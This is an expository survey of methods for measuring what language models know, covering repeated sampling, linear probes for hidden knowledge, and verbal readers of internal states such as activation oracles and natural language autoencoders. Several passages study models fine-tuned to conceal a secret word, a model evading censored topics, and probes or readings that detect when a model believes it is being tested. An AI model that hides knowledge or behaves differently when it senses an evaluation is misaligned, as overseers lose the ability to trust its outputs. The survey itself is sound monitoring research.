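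An answer that never appears in 128 samples may still have a small probability. If the model gives it 1% of the time, the chance of missing it in all 128 is 0.99<sup>128</sup>, or about 28%. Yang and colleagues also found that the trained models needed only one or two attempts to match the untrained ones' results from 16 or 32. With 256 attempts each, their results were much closer. The researchers conclude that the training mostly made existing knowledge easier to recall.

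The most useful training questions were those whose answers had never appeared in the 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. The model had 40 further attempts at each question during training (five answers in each of eight rounds), and an occasional correct answer was enough for reinforcement to begin. The models did not improve meaningfully on SimpleQA, a very difficult benchmark where they started at 4 to 5%, probably because correct answers were too rare to reinforce.

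The models may have partly learned what kind of answer the test expects, as happened with optimised prompts on LAMA. Two results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Training on one set of questions also improved accuracy on the others, except SimpleQA, and ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers, which should teach the same thing, helped much less.

The gains may still be smaller than they look. In a check of the judge, human raters accepted 56 of 100 answers from before training and 64 of 100 from after it, a gain of 8 points. The judge accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14, because it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers from before training but only 5 from after it. The sample is small, but some of the measured gain probably came from answers becoming easier to grade.

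*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning that a model writes before it answers a factual question.

### What a missing fact can mean

A description of a model's knowledge built by asking it questions depends on how easily the model can recall each fact, which can change while the parameters stay the same. Without reasoning, GPT-5 knew about 62% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and the figure rose to 84% when they included facts it knew only with reasoning. Two researchers could therefore publish very different lists of what GPT-5 knows, each accurate for the setting used.

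The direction of the questions also affects which facts a crawl finds. A model may mention the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis without doing the reverse, so a crawl that reaches the Boardwalk first may miss Oasis. This may explain some of the missing spouses in GPT-4.1's crawl. A crawl that queries each subject only once will also almost always miss answers that the model gives once in a hundred attempts.

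The passage test can show that some of these facts are stored, but it cannot replace a crawl, because someone must already know the fact and have a text that leads up to it. The test therefore has the same availability bias as any fixed set of questions. It is most useful for checking a particular gap. If a crawl returns nothing about where Oasis first played, a researcher can give the model the passage and see whether it supplies the name. A correct answer would be good evidence that the crawl's questions caused the gap, but a wrong answer would not rule out that another prompt might have worked.

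Calderon and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of hidden knowledge, which seems to be available only from a model's internal states. Perhaps the model could state some of it if researchers found a prompt that provided the right context.

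## Do internal states hold knowledge that prompting misses?

A probe can sometimes pick out the right answer to a question that the model keeps getting wrong. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues called this hidden knowledge, defined it formally and found it in all three models they tested. Later work has raised doubts about how much of this knowledge prompting misses.

### A definition based on ranking

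The definition puts the ranking test from the Paris example into a formula. Let *A* be the correct answers to a question *q*, *W* the wrong ones, and *S*(*q*, *a*) the score that some method gives to answer *a*. The model's knowledge according to that method is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

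The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a tie counts as 0. Random scores would give a *K* of about one half. If a fact has several questions with different wordings, *K* is the average over them.

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens, while an internal score can use everything the model computes along the way. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score *T* satisfies

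$$\bar{K}(T) > \max_{S\ \text{external}} \bar{K}(S) + \Delta$$

where the bar means an average over the facts and Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences. A single internal score is enough, but it has to beat every external one, including scores based on prompts that nobody has written yet. An experiment can therefore only approximate the right-hand side.

Gekhman and colleagues used three external scores:

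- The generation score is the probability that the model would produce the answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
- The per-token score is the geometric mean of those probabilities, so that long answers don't lose out merely for being long.
- The verification score comes from a second prompt, which contains the question and a proposed answer and tells the model to reply "A" if the answer is correct and "B" if it is incorrect. The score is the probability of "A" when those are the only two choices.

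Their internal score was the output of a linear probe on the model's internal state after the model had processed the question and the answer.

### Who makes the Volvo B58?

Volvo Buses makes the Volvo B58 bus, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Gekhman and colleagues give these scores for six answers by Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model from 2024.

| Answer | Correct? | Generation | Per token | Verification | Probe |
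|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation score ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", so three of its four pairs are ordered correctly. It ranks "Volvo Buses" last, so all four of its pairs are ordered wrongly.

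The per-token score loses one of those pairs because "BMW Group" moves just ahead of "Volvo". The figures are consistent with "Volvo" being two tokens long (0.110² ≈ 0.012) and "BMW Group" three (0.114³ ≈ 0.001), presumably counting an end-of-answer token.

The verification score does much better, getting five of the eight pairs right. "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which counts as a miss. "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW engines" and "Stellantis".

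Only the probe gets all eight right, and it puts "Volvo" ahead of "BMW Group" by only 0.015. All six of its scores are also below one half, so if it were used to label each answer true or false, it would label both correct ones false. *K* depends only on the order of the answers, so a perfect *K* doesn't mean the probe would label a correct answer true when scoring it alone.

### Three models and 1,700 questions

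The study used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are all now old and small. The questions came from Wikidata triples with four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question normally has only one. Each model got about 1,700 test questions, with a single wording per question.

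To collect plausible answers, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more. For 64% of questions, none of these exactly matched the answer in Wikidata, so they added that answer by hand. A model judge then marked every candidate as right or wrong. People checked 1,080 of its decisions, and its estimated accuracy was over 99%.

The probe had a higher average *K* than any external score for every model and every relation. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages compare two ranking scores, so they don't measure the share of a model's knowledge that prompting misses.

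In 7.2% of questions, or about 120 per model, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%. The paper's introduction puts this share at 9%, apparently under looser conditions. The Volvo question would not count, because the model generated "Volvo" at least once. Luck can explain few of these cases. The judge's totals for the questions about marriages imply over 200 different candidates per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

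Hidden knowledge was less useful in practice than these figures suggest. When the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the list raised it to 32.0%, but this is only possible in an experiment. Gemma gained only one percentage point from the probe's choices despite having the largest gap. Choosing by the generation score gave 22.3%. The researchers don't report the result of choosing by the verification score, which would have been a stronger baseline.

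### A different prompt narrows the gap

The verification score was the best external score for all three models and all four relations. For Llama, the probe outperformed this score by considerably less than it outperformed the other two. Looking only at the answers Llama was likely to generate would have made much more of its knowledge seem hidden. Asking it to check an answer instead of producing one brought much of that knowledge into the output.

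A measured gap therefore depends on the prompts in the comparison, and a better prompt can only reduce it. Gekhman and colleagues tried asking the models to rate answers on numerical scales, which worked poorly. They didn't optimise the wording of the prompts that asked for answers, and they acknowledge that a carefully written instruction might do significantly better. But they also tried only one kind of probe, and a better probe would widen the gap.

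### What a probe learns from its training

Probes learn from labelled examples, so a common objection is that the knowledge might come from the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. They then randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself.

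The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good in the first column, but the larger network's success is weaker evidence about ELMo because that network can memorise almost anything. This is one reason researchers, including Gekhman and colleagues, prefer linear probes.

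*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its random label in a control task never changes, so the best possible probe for that task only memorises each word's label.

*Inside-Out* tested its probe on facts the probe hadn't seen in training, so memorising is not the main worry. The researchers removed overlapping questions, and for marriages they also made sure that no person in a training question was the answer to a test question. A probe could still learn a shortcut that works on new facts.

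One such shortcut is detecting whether the model is familiar with the subject. If the training examples are a model's own answers, the right ones come mostly from subjects it knows and the wrong ones mostly from subjects it doesn't. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model's internal states look much the same when it recalls a fact and when a strong association leads it to a wrong answer, as "B58" might lead to "BMW". It concludes that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true.

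Gekhman and colleagues designed their training set to avoid this problem. They used 2,000 questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model had produced at a high temperature. Familiarity is then the same for both answers in a pair, so it can't help the probe during training. It can't help in the test either, because *K* compares answers to the same question.

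This solution may have introduced another cue. In training, the right answers all matched Wikidata's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling, so the probe may have learned to prefer tidy names in Wikidata's style. The correct answers that the researchers added to the test also came from Wikidata. Testing a classifier that saw only the text of the questions and answers would show how much this matters, but the researchers compared the probe only with scores from the model's outputs.

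Such a comparison can change the conclusion. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write the conclusions of logical arguments, then predicted which ones were correct. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random correct case scores higher than a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing. For a model with four billion parameters, a probe reached 0.82, but predictions from ten simple features of the text, such as its length, reached 0.95. The model's wrong answers were often fragments, which are easy to spot. A short name such as "BMW Group" offers far fewer clues, so the probe in *Inside-Out* probably relies less on such features.

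A good control targets the specific shortcut researchers suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, so position still predicts the labels but nothing else about the states does. The real probes' AUC is still higher than the control's, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

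### Ranking an answer and producing it

Another objection is that ranking a supplied answer is easier than producing one. This explains part of the gap between the answers the models generated and those the probe identified. But it doesn't explain why the probe ranked answers better than the verification score did, since the verification prompt also supplies the answer.

A more serious limitation for describing what a model knows is that someone has to think of each candidate answer before this kind of probe can test it. The probe therefore can't produce a list of facts, and it has the same availability bias as a fixed set of questions.

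If Calderon and colleagues are right that a better context could elicit hidden knowledge, the probe's results would still hold, because the fact would be in the parameters either way. But the failure to elicit it would be a limit of one prompt, not of prompting in general.

The later study of reasoning by Gekhman and colleagues gives this view some support, since reasoning also helped models recall facts from the same four relations. The weakest of the three models, Qwen3-32B, gained the most. On SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions the model got right at least once in many attempts. The researchers take this as a sign that weaker models have more hidden knowledge, but they measured only outputs and did not train probes on these models.

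Researchers could test this directly by taking the 7.2% of questions on which the probe succeeded and the model failed, then giving the model a passage that leads up to the answer or letting it reason first. If the model then answered most of them correctly, Calderon and colleagues would be right about these cases. If it still failed, the probe would have found something that prompts could not easily elicit.

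### How much do the outputs already reveal?

The probabilities behind a model's final answer contain more information than the answer itself, so a fair test compares the probe with those probabilities. Villuri and colleagues made this comparison with three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family. The models read some premises and a proposed conclusion, then said whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the 1,200 cases.

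| Model | Correct answers | AUC of the YES–NO score | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model answered "YES" to all 1,200 cases, so its answers gave no information about which conclusions were valid. Yet the lead of "YES" over "NO" in its output scores was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Counting "YES" as the answer only when its lead passed one fitted threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt instead raised it to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the scores so that about half of them favoured "NO".

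The 8B model had a different problem, which was that 113 of its replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Reading the output scores directly with a fitted threshold gave 94.2%. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores.

That is too broad as a criticism of *Inside-Out*. A badly placed threshold can make every answer "YES", but it doesn't change the order of the scores, and *K* measures only the order. The verification score in *Inside-Out* is also essentially the same as the YES–NO score, and the probe clearly beat it. The two studies may be right about different tasks. The logic task gives the model everything it needs in the prompt, whereas the questions about spouses and record labels require it to recall a fact from its parameters.

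The criticism applies fully to studies that compare a probe only with a model's final answers, and comparing it with a single output score can also exaggerate the advantage of internal states. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the internal states for right and wrong answers to 50 questions, then used the resulting direction to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 59% on a set of science questions, compared with 46% for choosing the option with the highest probability per token. A verification prompt might have narrowed this gap, since the verification score always did better than the per-token score in *Inside-Out*.

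The largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where Llama's accuracy rose from 29% to 80%. But for the three smallest models, a direction taken from the science questions raised TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, while one taken from TruthfulQA's own questions raised it by about 40 points. The authors believe that the TruthfulQA direction separates cautious answers from overconfident ones. If so, it may have picked up the tone of correct TruthfulQA answers from just 50 examples, rather than facts that the model had failed to state.

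Several studies that try to predict a model's errors have found that internal states often add little:

- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence visible in the output removed 60.3% of the probes' signal, on average across 14 models. The rest was not recoverable from the output.
- In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to the information from outputs raised the AUC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model on multiple-choice questions. On a task about whether identifiers exist, the gains were below 0.005, because the outputs and the identifiers themselves already predicted nearly all the errors.
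- In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), features of the question, such as its category, predicted whether the answer would be correct almost as well as a probe did. The probe was 2.4 percentage points better overall and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions.

These studies compare answers to different questions, so a probe can score well by recognising hard questions. A simple rule based on the question's category can also score well. *K* removes that advantage, and the small gains here don't contradict the larger gap in *Inside-Out*.

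*Revealing economic facts* (2025) also provides evidence on the other side, from larger models. It used their internal states to estimate economic statistics. A linear model trained on a few dozen known values was often more accurate than the figure the language model gave in text, especially for less common statistics. This held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons before answering. The linear model could have learned what typical figures look like from the known values, but its estimates were still more accurate than the text answers when it was trained only on other statistics. This makes it harder to attribute the whole advantage to the known values. A language model may represent a quantity roughly but be bad at turning it into a number, and a linear model can do that conversion.

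### Analogies in sermons and stories

Probes don't always do better than prompts. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 models on two kinds of analogy. In the rhetorical task, the model had to find phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that mirror each other, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". In the narrative task, it had to find stories with the same moral. In one pair of stories, an entrepreneur is grateful for early hardships and a village presenter grows stronger with every obstacle.

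For each phrase or story, the models ranked a list of candidates. The table gives the mean average precision, which is 1 when all the true matches are ranked above all other candidates.

| Method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 probe | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 0.17–0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On the rhetorical task, the probe scored 0.93 and the prompted model 0.18, but this gap is weak evidence about whether Llama understood the rhetoric, because the probe had information that the prompts left out. Phrases that mirror each other are usually close together in a sermon, and a rule that ranked candidates only by their distance scored 0.98, better than the probe. Adding the internal states to the distance improved the result by only 0.0002. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the probe's signal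 is mostly about position, not meaning. They had shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove that clue.

On the stories, the probe and the prompts did equally badly. When prompted, the Llama models ranked a true match above a false one slightly less than half the time, which is no better than guessing. The models may have had no hidden knowledge of these analogies for a probe to find.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both tasks with prompts alone, so the Llama models' failure was not due to a general limit of prompting. These results don't show whether GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also hold knowledge that they don't express, and nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can train probes on them to find out.

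### Probes change with the prompt too

A model computes its internal states from a prompt, so changing the prompt can change what a probe finds in them, just as rewording a question can change the model's answer. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, demonstrated this for probes meant to detect whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Researchers build such a probe by averaging the internal states for prompts that announce a test, averaging those for prompts that look like ordinary use, and taking the difference between the two averages. They then measure how well this direction separates other prompts of the two kinds.

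Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, giving 36 pairs, and kept the rest of the text identical. Across four Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes, the probe's score correlated positively with model size for 21 pairs and negatively for 15. The same test wording, paired with three different wordings for ordinary use, gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Researchers could have found that larger models are more aware of tests, less aware or neither, depending on a choice of wording that they might not have thought important.

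One model can easily distort a correlation across four, but positive and negative correlations also both appeared across six sizes of Qwen3. Differences between the models themselves accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. More test items would hardly help, because the models' ranking changes with the wording. Noël recommends using many wordings and reporting the score for each.

This concerns a different concept and kind of probe from *Inside-Out*, whose probe learned from answers labelled right or wrong. Gekhman and colleagues also read the internal states from the verification prompt instead of the ordinary question, and their probe did about equally well. Two prompts are a small sample, but the result suggests that probes for factual answers may be less sensitive to the prompt.

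Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, made probes more stable by describing each internal state by its angles to the states for a few hundred shared examples. A probe trained on one model can then work on another. On MMLU, a probe that predicts the correct option had an AUC of 0.96 both on the model it was trained on and on other models. On TruthfulQA, the AUC fell from 0.89 on the original model to 0.73 on others. The probes also worked well when the prompts changed. However, the models often choose the correct option on such tests themselves, so a probe that predicts it doesn't necessarily reveal anything that prompting would miss.

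Noël's result is a particular reason to be cautious about the difference between Gemma's 57% gap and Llama's 14%. Gemma didn't support the separate instructions that Llama and Mistral received, and a combined version worked poorly, so Gekhman and colleagues wrote a different prompt for it. They attribute the difference to the models, perhaps to their training or architecture, but some of it may come from the prompts, and the study can't separate the two.

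## Do verbal readings of internal states reveal more than the text alone?

A probe can only score answers that someone supplies. Newer methods use a second language model, the reader, to turn internal states into sentences. These sentences could include something that nobody thought to test, but they could also just repeat the text the studied model was processing or add information from the reader's own training.

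*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trained a reader to answer open-ended questions about internal states. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) then trained readers on a wider mix of tasks.

### How an Activation Oracle works

Suppose that a model has learned that an invented person, Maria Silva, likes pizza. To read this from its internal states, a researcher would do the following:

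1. Run the model on "My name is Maria Silva" and save the vector for each token at a middle layer.
2. Give the oracle, a fine-tuned copy of the original model, a prompt with one placeholder token for each saved vector and a question about the person's favourite food.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved vector to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle answer in ordinary text.

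If *h* is the oracle's vector at a placeholder and *v* is the saved vector, the oracle continues with

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector. The formula gives the saved vector the same length as the oracle's own, so the method needs no adjustment for vectors from different layers.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions given to the studied model, such as what tone it should take. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle receives the vectors for a few tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

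The oracles' training vectors all come from the original model, but Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on copies that had learned facts about 100 invented people. For the open models, the oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracles were right 35% of the time. The open models could state over 80% of these facts when asked directly, so questioning them worked far better than reading their internal states. Oracles are more useful for knowledge that a model conceals, which the next section covers.

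### A baseline that sees only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two earlier methods for reading internal states need those states to pass the usual tests. Patchscopes inserts a single vector into a copy of the model without further training, while LIT, the method from *LatentQA*, trains the copy and inserts the vectors for every token. The test used six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency (United States, currency, dollar). For the baseline, the same model received the original text and the question, with no vectors. The table shows the average accuracy.

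| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

LIT did better than the baseline on a few relations. With Llama, it named an athlete's sport in 84% of cases, compared with 76% from the text alone. But it was worse at naming the country a dish comes from (45% compared with 58%).

These results show that the test doesn't distinguish between two kinds of success. A reader may find "dollar" in the studied model's internal states, or it may recover the words "United States" from them and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. The results don't show that LIT ignored the vectors, which were its only source of information about the subject.

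Li and colleagues tested whether the second route would work. They trained a Llama model to reconstruct a text from its vectors, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama model. This method averaged 64%, the same as LIT. With only one vector, the reconstructions were poorer and the best version averaged about 30%. Patchscopes averaged 38%, but it had an attempt at every layer and needed only one to succeed. With a single attempt, it averaged about 10%.

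The researchers also devised the test that uses made-up people. In the first version, the people's attributes suited their names, and LIT named the right country in 72% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, although the studied model had learned the shuffled facts. When the attributes were made up as well, every method scored zero.

The last experiment reversed the roles, so the reader had learned the made-up facts and the vectors came from a model that had not. An accurate reader should have scored close to zero, but LIT averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%. These correct answers came from the reader, though some may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. In a similar test where the studied model also knew the facts, the averages were 24% and 35%, so the studied model's knowledge seems to have made little difference.

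A reading is evidence about the studied model only if it contains something true that the reader could not have got from the text or its own knowledge. Activation Oracles partly pass this test. Karvonen and colleagues used shuffled attributes and a prompt that contained only a name, and the oracle had never learned the facts. But their baseline was an untrained reader, and training may have made the oracles better at guessing. A stricter control would be to ask a trained oracle the same questions without giving it any activation vectors.

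### Same words, different internal states

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, applied published oracles for Qwen3 to new tasks. In one, the studied model received a problem about a swimming pool, either complete or with the dimensions missing. Either way, it later wrote neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to". The oracle received only the vectors for such a phrase and had to say whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. Perhaps the vectors for the phrase didn't contain the difference, which a probe could have been used to check.

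About 600,000 of the million training examples involve predicting nearby tokens, so the oracles are heavily trained to recover text. In another test, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The researchers then changed the earlier mistake but kept the tokens under study identical. Whenever the oracle correctly changed its explanation, it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens.

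The oracle's own knowledge caused a different problem. Qwen3 knows about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but evades questions about them, and an oracle made from Qwen3 has the same knowledge. When asked what the model was hiding, a plain copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well as the oracle. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no vectors at all, apparently because its training had weakened the censorship.

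One result does show a verbal reading revealing more than the text alone. Researchers pushed the model's internal states slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected this while the text still looked almost normal, but a model that read only the text did not.

### Better oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text recovery less useful during training in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from the model's internal states. They also used vectors from five layers instead of one, trained on text written by the studied model itself, and inserted the vectors more strongly.

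On Bauer and colleagues' own benchmark, where 0 means chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The answers became more specific and contained fewer made-up details, but the researchers call the gain in capability marginal and warn that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

They also found that some of the earlier failures came from the scoring. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. When asked whether a user's opinion had swayed an answer, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than guessing. But its preference for "Yes" over "No" separated the swayed answers from the others with an AUC of 0.83. Villuri and colleagues found much the same with the small Qwen model that always answered "YES".

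Repeating the question helps to filter out made-up answers. In a test where the studied model was hiding a secret word, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.3% in cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met this threshold.

### What an oracle learns to ignore

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the particular model it will examine can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on the internal states of each copy.

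| The oracle's training vectors came from | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The blind spot was specific to the word rather than the model. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability but "moon" a much higher one. With models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

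A probe could still detect the missing word in the oracle's internal states, and undoing the fine-tuning in some of its middle layers made the word more probable again. So the oracle had the information but had learned not to output it, probably because "leaf" left a trace in nearly all the training vectors but was hardly ever the right answer.

Training on the original model avoids this problem. But even then, an oracle might learn to ignore anything that is always present in the model's internal states, and a global explanation would need to include those things.

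### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest its own answer, so an oracle that is asked whether the user is Russian may simply agree. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method uses two copies of the studied model. The first turns a vector into a few short passages of text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. Both copies start by learning from summaries written by Claude. Further training then rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

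$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

where *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Readers for three Claude models, all since superseded, reached 0.6 to 0.8. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 0.7 for a Qwen model.

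In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line mentions a carrot and ends in "grab it". The reading at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Anyone could guess that from the text, so the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the reading, along with related words, and converted both versions back into vectors. They then pushed the model's internal state in the direction of the difference between the two vectors, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. So the state that the reading described affected what the model wrote.

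Readings also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one reading named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for themes and trusting a claim more when it recurs at several tokens.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the vector, not that it is true. The original paper's results support this objection. Deleting true claims from a reading damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the topic damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones, so a false claim, such as the name of the wrong Korean chronicle, can apparently still help identify the right vector.

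### Comparing these readings with the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore looked for things that a model registers but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and the native language of someone writing in English, from either the text or readings of the model's own internal states at four to eight random places in the text. The model was more accurate with the readings for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried.

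That is good evidence that Qwen3-8B's internal states contain information that it fails to use when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen, so giving the text to a stronger model is a better way to find out when a book was written. The readings are useful for finding out what information Qwen's internal states contain.

Readings became less informative about a book's period after the first fifth of training, even though the reconstructions kept improving. This is another sign that good reconstruction does not guarantee a useful description.

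In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable result. They collected surprising behaviour from ordinary conversations and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would matter. Its predictions were no better with readings from Activation Oracles or natural language autoencoders than with the conversation alone. The conclusion was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

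The readings usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that internal states may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt, in which case a better reader wouldn't help.

### From single passages to a whole model

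A reading describes one moment in one text, so a global explanation would have to combine many readings. The first obstacle is the compute this would take. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each vector, so reading every token of a 10,000-token conversation would produce about five million tokens.

Reading only some of the tokens takes less compute but misses information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined 12 models that were hiding a secret word, and the word appeared in the readings at only 14 to 27% of positions. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the vectors over a stretch of text. This made it easier to detect that a model was inventing records, because the signs were spread across the invented passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one point.

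Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have come closest to a general finding about a model. They took verbal readings at 50 random tokens in each of many conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the conversations in which any reading suggested that the model thought it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened on 26% of problems in a well-known programming benchmark but in less than 1% of ordinary use.

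The percentages are useful only for comparison, because reading more tokens would raise them. More realistic prompts tended to lower the percentages, as expected if the readings were right. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the internal states merely reflected that a prompt looked artificial. The researchers also chose the topic in advance, so availability bias remains.

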